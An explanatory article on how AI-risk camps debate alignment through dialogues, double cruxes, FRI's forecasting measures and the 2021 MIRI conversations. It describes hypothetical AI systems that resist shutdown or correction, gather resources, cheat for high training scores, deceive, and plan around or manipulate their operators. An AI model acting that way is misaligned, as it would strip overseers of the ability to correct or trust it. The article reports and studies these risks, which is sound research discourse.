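# Dialogues, bets and adversarial collaborations between camps in AI alignment

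## Who disagrees, and about what

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Much of the early work came from people who feared that a system far more capable than humans, pursuing the wrong goals, could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. People still disagree about how likely this is, and published estimates range from close to zero to 99.99%. Since 2008, and more often since 2021, some of them have tried to settle the question through structured dialogues, public bets, a forecasting tournament and research that opponents designed jointly, but few ended up much closer to agreement.

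### How alignment could fail

Developers build a modern AI system by running a learning algorithm on large amounts of data and adjusting the system according to its output, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that has worked on alignment for two decades, starts its case for alarm from this fact. *The Problem*, an introduction MIRI posted in February 2025, separates two difficulties. Outer alignment means choosing the right goal for a system. Inner alignment means getting any particular goal into the system, and MIRI thinks this is the more basic obstacle, because training acts on visible behaviour and many different internal goals could produce the same behaviour. Its analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that left more offspring, yet humans ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which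 served them well until junk food was invented.

A wrong goal does little harm in a weak system, but MIRI argues that it becomes dangerous in a system persistent enough to be useful for long and difficult tasks. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to reach it if it stays switched on, keeps the goal unchanged and controls more resources, so human attempts to correct it become obstacles to work around. The system doesn't need human-like desires to behave this way, just as the chess program Stockfish plays relentlessly to win without having any. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but the first failure of a system able to overpower its makers might leave nobody to learn from it.

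That system does not exist yet, so the people below are arguing mostly about machines that nobody has been able to examine. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged present systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

### The camps and their estimates

A camp here is an informal group of people who share an estimate of the risk from AI and the reasons for that estimate. Many in the field call a person's estimate their "p(doom)", meaning the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe.

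Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, stand near the pessimistic end. TIME counts Yudkowsky among the founders of the alignment field. By late 2021 he was calling the outlook "incredibly grim", according to MIRI's index of its conversations from that year, because he saw almost no progress on the problem and had no promising idea of his own for changing that. He and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The closest figure to a current estimate for their camp is from the same year, when MIRI wrote that its research leadership would put the chance of human extinction "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares emphasized threshold effects in intelligence and the lack of any second attempt.

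Other researchers take the danger seriously enough to spend their careers on it, but expect better odds and more warning. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center after working at OpenAI, gave his fullest set of numbers in 2023, when he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a forum post that charts his figures, shows that 15 of those percentage points came from systems that humans build. The other 7 came from still smarter systems that AI might build later. Christiano told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. He thought that nobody yet knows how hard the problem is, and had little sympathy for confidence either that the risk is real and hard to fix or that it is not.

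In August 2019, Rohin Shah, who now leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, guessed very roughly that there was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people concerned with the long-run future. He gave this guess in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* and had not yet adjusted it for other researchers' opinions. Wiblin, who interviewed him on 4 December 2025, summed up his view of catastrophic misalignment as "plausible but unlikely".

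In that interview, for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shah responds to a common argument that people will sometimes reward a system for deceiving them by giving it inaccurate feedback during training. The interviewer credited this argument to the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Shah accepts that this could easily happen. But he expects developers to train systems on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, and thinks this would naturally produce a system that cheats for a high score within that period, whereas taking over the world requires a goal with a much longer horizon. He also expects many of the underlying difficulties, such as checking work that humans struggle to follow, to appear early enough for researchers to make progress on them. He is not much reassured by how well current models behave, since they are not yet capable enough to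 pose the problems that worried him. He grants that a system might behave well until it had the power to succeed at something worse.

Cotra belongs in this camp because of arguments of that sort, and she joined Christiano in debating Yudkowsky in 2021. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, avoids giving a probability of doom. In an interview for the podcast Manifold, recorded after the MIRI book came out, he called talk of p(doom) a "coalitional" strategy, a way to win others' support. He thinks Yudkowsky's core argument, that one should be very careful when building things smarter than oneself, is solid but too abstract to justify how heavily Yudkowsky relies on it. He considers a gradual doom scenario most plausible, in which political conflict inside the United States or China leads officials to hand more and more of government to AI systems,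 and human oversight shrinks without any identifiable moment at which people lose control.

Better-known people also give estimates in this wide middle range. Axios reported in September 2026 that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, at 10% to 20%. Hinton had said in April 2024 that he thought the risk was above 50%. He has also said that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess, and it is hard to tell from the figures alone how much his opinion changed.

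The sceptics think catastrophe is unlikely this century, or far off. They include many superforecasters, people with a proven record in short-range forecasting tournaments, who rated the danger well below specialists' estimates in a 2022 tournament. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls every such estimate a wild guess and thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed statement of the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They decline to give probabilities. They count electricity as a "normal" technology, and they expect AI to have a large effect too, but over decades, because firms and institutions have to reorganise before a new technology changes much. Factories, for example, took nearly forty years to become more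 productive with electric power.

That slowness is also why they worry less about misalignment. They argue that organisations don't give important decisions to a system that has failed at minor ones, so a machine that took orders too literally, with disastrous results, would show the fault early and its owners would shut it down. They regard deception as an engineering problem. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide deck on the same work, Narayanan answers a question about how well prepared the world is for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." The weak point in this reasoning is the one Shah concedes, that a system that behaves well in small matters may not keep doing so if it can tell when the stakes have changed.

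### A choice that turns on the dispute

Governments have to decide how widely to let powerful AI spread. If MIRI is right, they should stop its development before anyone reaches superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at everything. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team have drafted an international agreement to do this. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training, restrict dangerous research and verify that the parties comply.

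Narayanan and Kapoor think a policy of this kind would do harm if AI is a normal technology. Restricting powerful models to a few organizations would increase market concentration and deprive defenders, such as people who look for flaws in critical software, of tools that attackers may get anyway. They would rather build resilience, partly by supporting openly available models. They admit that this openness could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if the other camp is right. Some measures, such as greater transparency from AI companies, help in either case. But they see little room for compromise on how widely to share the models themselves, which is a practical reason to find out who is right.

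### Facts, probabilities and the meaning of the question

Some of the disagreement is about facts that will eventually become known. In December 2025, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the law and security publication Lawfare reduced the case for doom to three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. The last includes the dispute over takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the economy over years before it far surpasses people, which gives them time to notice trouble and respond. In a hard takeoff, the jump is abrupt, with little warning in economic data. Christiano expects something close to a slow takeoff and Yudkowsky a hard one. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff altogether.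 The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers them at length, disputing among other things that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress.

People can also accept much the same argument but assign different probabilities to its conclusion. Shah told 80,000 Hours that he accepts Yudkowsky's reasoning as an account of why misaligned goals are plausible, but does not see how it shows that they are extremely likely. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to an optimistic blogger, points out that the MIRI book defends the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods. Whether a reader should be more than 90% sure of that claim is a separate question, and evidence against being that confident need not refute the claim.

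Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance, if nobody intervened, was either zero or one, and more measurement settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade mostly reflects events that have not happened yet, so more measurement cannot remove the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is like the asteroid, in that the real risk may be zero and research might show whether it is. If they are right, two camps that look at the same research should eventually converge, meaning that the gap between their estimates should narrow. If one person goes from 80% to 85% and another from 10% to 15%, both have changed their estimates, but they have not converged, because they are still 70 points apart.

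Finally, people may be answering different questions. Besides his 22% for a takeover, Christiano in 2023 gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI arriving, and a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future in the same period. Any of the three could be quoted as his p(doom). The answer depends as much on the conditions assumed as on the outcome. His 15% for a takeover by human-built systems assumed that people would try to prevent one. If nobody tried, he said, he would put it nearer 50%, though he doubted that "no effort" described a coherent possibility. MIRI's figure assumes no aggressive policy response, so 50% is the fairer comparison, though an imperfect one, since MIRI was estimating extinction and Christiano takeover. MIRI's odds differ from Christiano's by a factor of about fifty if his figure is 15%, and by a factor of nine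 if it is 50%. The two still disagree, but a good part of the apparent gap came from how the questions were worded.

The remedy is to operationalise the disagreement, which means turning it into a question whose answer both sides would recognise. Jhrosenberg, one of the researchers on a Forecasting Research Institute study of AI risk, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the team had defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". Such a collapse meant that either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the human population stayed below 1 million, for at least a million consecutive years beginning before 2100. A definition like this can't settle a bet, because nobody could wait a million years to check the result, but it does ensure that two people who say 5% and 50% are talking about the same event. It excludes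 a future in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent control of machines, although that future could well fall within Christiano's 46%.

### The methods

Dialogue is the oldest method. People from different camps question each other at length, often looking for a crux, a belief that, if changed, would also change their answer to the main question. People who bet choose a future event whose probability they disagree about, write down how they will decide whether it happened, and stake money or reputation on the outcome. In a persuasion tournament, many forecasters answer the same questions and earn rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improve other people's forecasts. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design research together and agree beforehand what would count as evidence.

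## What a crux is and how its strength is measured

A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change a person's answer to a disputed question. Suppose a mother wants her daughter's school to introduce a uniform because she thinks uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. If she would drop the idea on learning that uniforms don't have this effect, her belief that they do is a crux.

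She may also think that a uniform saves time in the morning, but this is only a supporting reason, because she would still want one if it saved no time. Duncan Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a chapter of a handbook on reasoning, warns that people who want to win an argument may hide their real crux in a long list of supporting points so that the other side wastes its effort on those points. A survey of teasing at schools with and without uniforms would be evidence about whether the mother's crux is true, but she can name her crux before anyone has run a survey.

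Suppose a father at the same school opposes the uniform. If he would support it on learning that it stops pupils judging each other, that claim is a crux for him too, and because the two parents disagree about it, it is a double crux. They might also disagree about whether the uniform should be green, but that is only a point of difference, because settling the colour would change neither parent's mind about having a uniform.

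Some beliefs have no single crux. A person might have eight reasons for a view, any five of which would be enough, so losing one would not change the view. If someone thinks a conclusion follows only if every step of an argument holds, each step is a crux, but someone who sees many separate routes to it may have none.

### Double crux as a procedure

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning, taught people to search for such claims using a procedure also called double crux. Sabien wrote the first full account in 2016. Both people have to accept that they might be wrong, assume the other formed their belief for ordinary reasons, think the question has a true answer, and be curious about what it is. The procedure then has five steps.

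1. Find a disagreement. It can be a yes against a no, or a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Operationalise it. The parents agree on what counts as a uniform and which pupils would wear it. CFAR recommends specific cases, and actions rather than beliefs where possible, because people find it easier to discuss whether to do one thing before another than whether one thing is better.
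3. Look for double cruxes. Each parent lists their own cruxes before hearing the other's, and they compare the lists. They can also search together, by saying aloud what would change their minds.
4. Test the result in imagination. The mother pictures a world in which uniforms make no difference to how pupils judge each other, and asks herself whether she would really give up. If she hesitates, she has another reason that she has not yet stated.
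5. Repeat. The claim they have found may be as hard to settle as the original question, in which case they look for the crux behind it, until they reach something they can look up or test.

The parents succeed when they agree that the school should have uniforms if uniforms reduce this kind of judging, and should not if they don't. They may still disagree about uniforms. CFAR counts this as progress because the parents now agree about what the answer depends on and can look for evidence. But two people could reach this point without either changing their estimate of anything, so a double crux can succeed without producing any convergence.

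### How well it works

The evidence that double crux helps comes mostly from the people who taught it. CFAR reported that even clumsy attempts seemed to increase understanding and reduce conflict, but gave no figures. It called its teaching on how to find cruxes the weakest part of the method. Some people could name their cruxes easily, while others soon felt that their position was too basic to break down. The handbook chapter describes "some preliminary success" and adds that the technique had not been formally studied yet.

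Dan, a member of CFAR's staff, expected double crux to be especially useful for certain disagreements, such as when two founders disagree about where to put most of their company's effort, or when two people who want to do good disagree about whether to work for a cause directly or earn money to donate. These people have a practical choice to make and already share most of their aims. CFAR also hoped the method would help with heavier subjects, such as existential risk. Researchers who disagree about that subject share less, and they can rarely test a crux within a week.

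A reader of the handbook described discussing with several practitioners whether a surgeon was cutting a patient correctly, or a similar question, when none of them knew any medicine. They searched their own beliefs for a testable claim when they should have opened a textbook. He blamed the method for directing people's attention to what they already think. However, many questions about future AI can't be looked up in a textbook.

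Other readers suspected that finding cruxes helps little in itself, and that people benefit mainly from having a goal other than winning. Testing this would require comparing double crux with an equally friendly conversation without the search for cruxes. Another objection is that when people disagree about what counts as good evidence, each crux they find may lead back to that disagreement, which the procedure has no step for settling.

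The closest thing to a trial in the AI debate is a study that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI looked for cruxes together, partly in about 35 moderated video calls. They and the researchers came up with some 250 ideas, but neither group moved far towards the other. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether looking for cruxes works better than ordinary discussion. Opponents who do research together in other fields also report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

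### How far an answer can move a belief

The mother either wants a uniform or does not, but people who estimate the risk from AI usually have a number in mind, which the answer to a crux question raises or lowers. FRI therefore needed to measure how strong a crux is, and its measures are based on a rule about averages.

Let p be someone's present probability of a catastrophe, X an event that may or may not happen, and q the probability they give to X. Then

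p = q × p(given X) + (1 − q) × p(given not X)

Your present belief has to equal the average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is. If you expected your belief to rise on average, you would already have a reason to raise it.

Two illustrations in FRI's report follow this rule. A concerned participant starts at 25% and gives X a probability of 20%. The estimate falls to 6.2% if X happens and rises to 29.7% if it does not. The average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25.0%. A sceptic starts at 1% and also gives X a probability of 20%. The sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37% if X happens and falls to 0.41% if it does not. The average is 1.002%, or 1% after rounding.

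FRI used the rule to save its participants work. It asked them for their probability of X and their estimate if X happened, then calculated their estimate if X did not happen. Someone whose current estimate is 20%, who gives X a 35% chance and would move to 28% if it happened, must move to about 15.7% if it does not.

The rule also limits how much a sceptic can expect to learn. A very low estimate can still jump, but the person who holds it must think a jump unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to that estimate rising above 1%, since a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

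An event can change a forecaster's estimate of a risk without affecting the risk. Suppose the US government passes strict rules on AI. The rules might make a disaster less likely, but their passage might also be a sign that something alarming had happened, and a forecaster could reasonably become more worried. FRI's question didn't specify whether to count only the event's effects or also what its occurrence would indicate. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded from the participants' explanations that most had counted both. A crux can therefore be a sign of how high the risk is rather than something that changes it, unlike in the parents' disagreement, which was about what uniforms would do.

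### Value of information

Value of information is how far a person expects the answer to a question to change their belief about something else. FRI takes the size of the shift under each answer and weights it by how likely the person thinks that answer is. It measures size on a logarithmic scale, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The scale comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no event it is

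KL(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

and the value of information is

VOI = q × KL(p(given X), p) + (1 − q) × KL(p(given not X), p)

This is how much the forecaster expects their log score to improve. The log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. With base-10 logarithms, the formula reproduces FRI's published figures. It gives 0.0045 for the person who starts at 20%.

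A number like that means little alone, so FRI divides it by the most that any question could be worth to the same person, which is the value of asking an infallible oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance, that maximum is about 0.217, so a question worth 0.0045 has about 2% of the maximum value.

In FRI's illustration, the concerned participant's question scores about 0.0127 and the sceptic's about 0.0023. But the first score is about 5% of the concerned participant's maximum, while the second is between 9% and 10% of the sceptic's, because the sceptic, at 1%, has much less uncertainty to remove. FRI chose the numbers to match the strength of the median participant's best question in each group. At least half the participants therefore had a question at least that informative, but even for them most of the uncertainty would remain.

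FRI uses "crux" more narrowly than many people do. In Sabien's sense, a claim is a crux if settling it would change your mind, however unlikely you think that is. For a sceptic, the claim might be that some terrifying event will happen, even though they hardly expect it to. Rosenberg and colleagues call this a red flag, and its value of information can be close to zero.

### Value of discrimination

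A question can be informative to each of two people without bringing them together. Value of discrimination is how far FRI expects the answer to narrow the gap between two people's beliefs. If their estimates are a and b, FRI measures their disagreement as

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

which simplifies to (a − b) multiplied by the difference between the logarithms of their odds. One term is what the first person would gain in log score by adopting the second person's view if the second were right, and the other is the same with the roles exchanged. Then

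VOD = D(now) − [q* × D(given X) + (1 − q*) × D(given not X)]

The two people may disagree about how likely X is, so q* is a compromise. FRI multiplies their odds together, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability. If one says 99% and the other 1%, q* is 50%. A positive value means they should disagree less once they know the answer, and FRI calls the question a convergent crux, or a divergent one if the value is negative.

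In an example from FRI's appendix, one person gives a 60% chance of doom whether or not artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Another gives 60% if it arrives and about 0.4% if it does not, but thinks it has only a 1% chance of arriving, and so gives doom a 1% chance overall. Their disagreement is about 1.28, and the question of whether AGI arrives has a value of discrimination of about 0.52. That makes it a good convergent crux by FRI's measure, which only requires a crux to bring the two people closer. It is not a crux for the first person, who would stay at 60% either way, so it is not a double crux in Sabien's sense, which has to matter to both people.

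A given percentage reduction in disagreement on this logarithmic scale is not the same percentage reduction in the gap measured in percentage points. One real pair in the study stood 22.7 points apart. According to the report, a particular question would remove 5.35% of their disagreement and leave them 21.48 points apart on average. The 5.35% is right on the logarithmic scale, but 21.48 is what one gets by taking 5.35% off 22.7. The two possible gaps, 30.33 and 19.2 points, average 21.67 with the report's own weights, so the expected narrowing in points was about 4.5%. The error is small here, but the two scales can differ much more.

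### When an answer brings two people closer

It is easier to see why a crux narrows a gap, or fails to, in ordinary percentage points. Take two people, A and B, who give X the probabilities qA and qB. B's estimate will become b1 if X happens and b0 if it does not, and A knows this. By the rule about averages, B's present estimate is

qB × b1 + (1 − qB) × b0

A thinks X has probability qA, so A expects B to end up, on average, at

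qA × b1 + (1 − qA) × b0

Subtracting the first from the second gives the shift that A expects in B:

(qA − qB) × (b1 − b0)

A expects no average change in A's own estimate. From A's point of view, any expected narrowing therefore has to come from B.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A gives the disputed claim a 20% chance and X a 60% chance, while B gives the claim 1% and X 10%. B would move to 5.5% on the claim if X happened and to 0.5% if it did not. A then expects B to rise by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points, to 3.5%, which closes that much of the 19-point gap. To see B's side, suppose also that A would move to 26% if X happened and to 11% if it did not.

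| Invented example | A's estimate | B's estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| If X happens | 26% | 5.5% | 20.5 |
| If X does not happen | 11% | 0.5% | 10.5 |
| Average, as A expects it | 20% | 3.5% | 16.5 |
| Average, as B expects it | 12.5% | 1% | 11.5 |

A and B each expect the other to be the one who moves. Both also expect the gap between them to shrink, although it would grow if X happened, because A would then rise by more percentage points than B. Measured in percentage points, A expects the gap to shrink by 13% and B expects it to shrink by 39%. FRI's measure puts the reduction in their disagreement at about 43%. It counts even the case where X happens as progress, because A's estimate would go from twenty times B's (20% against 1%) to less than five times B's (26% against 5.5%).

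For A to expect B to come closer, three things have to be true. They must disagree about how likely X is, or qA − qB is zero. X must matter to B, or b1 − b0 is zero. And the person with the higher estimate of the risk must also give the higher probability to whichever answer would worry the other. If A gave X 10% and B gave it 60%, while X still worried B, A would expect B to move further away. (All this assumes that A stays above B whatever the answer. If their estimates could cross, part of the movement would open a new gap on the other side.)

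The condition about disagreement matters because a question whose probability both people agree on can never have a positive value of discrimination. FRI's two illustrations describe separate questions, but suppose they were one question, X, to which both people gave 20%. If X happened, the concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6.2% and the sceptic's would rise to 3.37%, leaving them less than three points apart, so X looks like an ideal double crux. But in the other 80% of cases they would be 29.3 points apart, which makes the average gap 24 points, exactly what it was at the start. On the logarithmic scale, their expected disagreement would rise by about 30%.

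FRI also calculated how much each group expected the other to learn, by combining one group's probability of X with the other group's shifts. In the invented example, A expects X to be nearly five times as informative to B as B does. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a large difference is an opportunity for a bet, since one side expects the other to be surprised. The calculation measures only how much a group would learn, so it cannot show whether the two groups would end up closer.

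These figures all assume that people will react to an answer as they said they would. Sabien warns that two people may settle a claim and find that one of them has not changed their mind about the main question. People may also interpret the same answer differently. If an AI system resisted shutdown, someone who already expected dangerous systems might picture it defying a government, while someone who did not might assume that it had met the resolution criteria on a technicality. FRI's report gives this as one possible reason its questions explained so little of the disagreement.

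### Whether a decisive question could exist

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) hoped for stronger cruxes than it found. In its summary of the study, FRI wrote that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would reduce their disagreement much in expectation. It explained, "If such a question existed, they would already disagree less."

This is logically wrong, and FRI's own report contains a counterexample. It imagines one person who gives extinction from AI a 1% chance and a second who gives it 40%. Both would go to 90% if AI enormously accelerated economic growth by 2030. If it did not, the first would fall to about 0.1% and the second to about 0.7%. Learning whether the acceleration happened would therefore remove 99.3% of their disagreement as FRI measures it. They are still 39 points apart today because the first gives the acceleration a 1% chance and the second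 gives it 44%. On average, the second expects the first to rise to almost 40%, and the first expects the second to fall to about 1.6%.

The remark does hold for people who agree about how likely X is. If they also agreed about how likely catastrophe would be given each answer, their present estimates would have to be the same, because they would be averaging the same numbers with the same weights. So if they are far apart on catastrophe, X cannot be decisive for them. In FRI's 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters often made similar forecasts about the near future of AI but disagreed about extinction, so the remark is a reasonable guess about this debate.

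For the groups in the 2023 study, a decisive question would have required an extreme disagreement about the next few years. The median sceptic began at 0.1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. If an event by 2030 would raise both to 90%, and its absence would lower both to roughly zero, the sceptic would have to give the event a chance of about one in 900, and the concerned participant about 28%. An event due within seven years on which two people disagreed that much would be an obvious thing for them to bet on.

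## The 2021 MIRI conversations on why alignment is hard

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo began debating in a chatroom whether aligning a very capable AI is as hard as Yudkowsky believed. Other researchers joined over the following months, and MIRI published the logs between November 2021 and early 2022. The logs include Yudkowsky's debate with Paul Christiano about takeoff speed, which led to a public bet. This section covers the conversations about alignment itself, which Yudkowsky had first with Ngo and then with Rohin Shah. Both men came away understanding Yudkowsky better, but neither came close to agreeing with him.

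### How the conversations worked

Ngo and Yudkowsky had already discussed by email whether an AI could have obedience as its goal. MIRI set up Discord channels for the debate, and Nate Soares moderated. On both 5 and 8 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky typed for about ninety minutes, took a break, and continued for at least another ninety, while others watched and sometimes commented. After each session, Ngo wrote a summary and Yudkowsky corrected it in the margin.

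Bensinger's *2021 MIRI Conversations* presents the logs in chronological order. The editors corrected typos and some confusing sentences, moved a few messages, and removed the names of people who didn't want to appear. MIRI says it cut nothing else of substance.

Yudkowsky opened by saying that the question was important and should be settled, hopefully that day. He later said that he didn't know if the talks would help, but that trying seemed better than saying nothing. Ngo wanted to make the intuitions behind Yudkowsky's views public. Soares hoped that Ngo would describe in writing how he understood Yudkowsky before and after the talks.

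Yudkowsky noticed a flaw in the format when he reread the logs. He had come wanting to address his guesses about Ngo's main sticking point, while Ngo had come with questions, so Yudkowsky sometimes seems to be dodging them. He thought it would have looked better if both had begun by stating their positions. CFAR's procedure, in which each side lists its own cruxes before hearing the other's, might have prevented this problem.

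The exchange with Shah began on 6 November, when he emailed both men a draft summary of their debate for his newsletter. Yudkowsky objected to parts of it, and the discussion continued on Discord for about a week. The series ended with an open question session on the forum LessWrong, planned for 2 March 2022.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky on dangerous planners

Yudkowsky asked readers not to call anything in the logs his main argument, because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions. The case he made to Ngo had five steps.

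1. Once anyone can build AGI, there will be three months to two years, at best, before so many people can build it that one of them destroys the world.
2. Someone must therefore use an AI to perform a "pivotal act", one drastic enough to stop everybody else. His example was to build microscopic machines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He said he did not actually plan this and used it only to show how much power was needed.
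3. An AI can't do this from a stock of memorised habits. It has to search through possible courses of action for one that leads to the wanted result. Yudkowsky calls this "consequentialism", a word that in ethics means judging acts by their results.
4. Such a search is dangerous however people package it, because the skills that plan the machines can also plan a way around the humans.
5. Present training methods will produce the general, dangerous kind of search by default, and people will have to control it correctly on the first serious attempt.

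He compared the fourth step to a system that learns to drive red cars and can then drive blue ones too, whether or not anyone wanted that. He insisted on the words "by default" in the fifth step, and corrected Ngo for writing in his summaries that alignment would fail. He thought that very little was impossible in principle, and that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would make the problem easy.

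Ngo's case had three steps.

1. Abilities that go together in humans may come apart in AI. Humans evolved in bodies that had to survive, in societies that rewarded seeking power. They inherit little knowledge through their genes, so each generation has to learn the world afresh. A network trained on mathematics or science faces much less of this pressure. The language model GPT-3 could do some reasoning without pursuing much of anything.
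2. An AI could therefore understand the world far better than people do while being much less "agentic", by which Ngo meant having large goals and pursuing them over long periods. A system trained on experiments lasting hours or days might lose the thread if someone ran it for a month.
3. Systems of this kind could make breakthroughs in alignment research before anyone builds the dangerous kind.

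Yudkowsky accepted much of the first step. He thought a fairly shallow system might even prove a theorem just beyond human reach, and said that if such a proof could save the world, he would immediately make it his line of research. He rejected the third step because a scientist, unlike a theorem-prover, has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments. An AI that solved alignment would also have to write AI code and model human psychology in detail, and he considered both more dangerous than designing nanomachines.

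Ngo rejected Yudkowsky's fourth step and doubted the second. He suggested that AI might help the United States and China monitor each other's projects, or produce demonstrations of danger that would persuade leaders to slow down. Yudkowsky thought the monitoring would be either politically impossible or too weak. He said that persuasion of that strength meant superhuman manipulation, which was about the worst skill to try to align.

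The dispute over the fourth step was about a planner that never acts, but only writes down a plan when someone gives it an imaginary situation and a goal. Ngo argued that such a system reasons about consequences without using its answers to pursue anything. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and the system might be slightly safer, but said that if someone described the real world to it, it would become the dangerous system with no other internal change. Ngo asked whether training could make a system spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if the system was designing nanomachines, spending 1% of its time on how to kill its operators would be lethal.

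Yudkowsky showed that the safe planner is close to a dangerous one, but he did not show that careful people would be unable to keep it safe. Ngo admitted that he had no specific plan for saving the world in mind. Without one, nobody could judge whether a system weak enough to be safe would be strong enough to help.

Soares used an analogy, which MIRI quotes in its index to the series, to explain why good planners resist correction. He compared a plan to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target, so it needs ways to refocus in fog and change direction when it meets a mirror. People who switch the AI off are like the fog, and people who change its aims are like the mirror. These people want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the ones they create. This property is called corrigibility, which Yudkowsky defines as the motives that would keep a system from wanting to kill you after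 you built it slightly wrong.

### Whether to trust an abstraction

Ngo thought Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake before. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had stressed how AI might improve itself. AI then became much more capable without doing so, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had perhaps missed this. Ngo complained that in both cases Yudkowsky relied too heavily on one very high-level abstraction.

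Yudkowsky replied that this might be how it feels to fail to understand an abstraction. He also pointed to a part of the 2008 debate that had gone his way. Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many fields, but GPT-3 generalised more, with a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued AI would.

Yudkowsky found consequentialism hard to explain, and thought people needed exercises to learn to recognize it, just as children need to count apples and coins before they understand that numbers add up to the same total in any order. He compared his listeners to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who answer each refutation with a more complicated design. But physicists trust the laws of thermodynamics because those laws have passed many tests, and Ngo wanted to know what tests Yudkowsky's idea had passed.

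On 14 September Ngo pressed Yudkowsky for predictions made in advance. According to a reader's notes on the MIRI conversations, Yudkowsky named the ability to copy a strawberry as the least impressive technology that he thinks nobody will have before the world ends. Years could pass without anyone learning anything from this prediction. The same reader found the session frustrating because the two spent so much time on how to reason and so little on AI, and wished that Soares had steered the discussion more firmly.

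Later that month, Ngo set out more of his own beliefs in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He began by observing that AI had met chess and other "grand challenges" with far less generality than people had expected it to need. He hoped that systems trained on limited tasks would keep improving while open-ended agents remained hard to build. The rest of his argument appears to be that weaker systems would misbehave visibly enough to alarm governments, and that the United States and China would then stop anyone else from taking the lead. Ngo thought stopping others would take about as much competence as banning chemical and biological weapons.

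The first two sessions produced four candidate cruxes.

| Candidate crux | Ngo | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could do decisive alignment research without entering extremely dangerous territory | Called it a crux for him | Thought it could not, and preferred other pivotal acts |
| Whether safer uses of AI could save the world | Set it aside and argued within Yudkowsky's framing | Called it a big crux for him |
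| Whether AI able to perform a pivotal act would by default try to shape the future (proposed by Soares) | Accepted it for alignment research and perhaps some other acts, but not for all | Gave no direct answer |
| Whether designing nanomachines takes a different kind of thinking from predicting how proteins fold | Raised the question, then moved on | Called it a possible crux for him |

The first two rows come close to a double crux. Ngo would have become more pessimistic if useful alignment research required dangerous AI, and Yudkowsky would have changed his plans if a safe system could do enough. But they had nothing to look up or test, and Ngo didn't want to debate the geopolitics because he felt less expert in it and found it more sensitive to discuss in public. On 14 September Soares raised the related questions of whether "non-scary" AI could end the period of danger and whether people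 would have much time to study it before scary AI arrived. The reader took Ngo to lean towards yes on both and Yudkowsky towards no.

### Shah and Yudkowsky on generalisation

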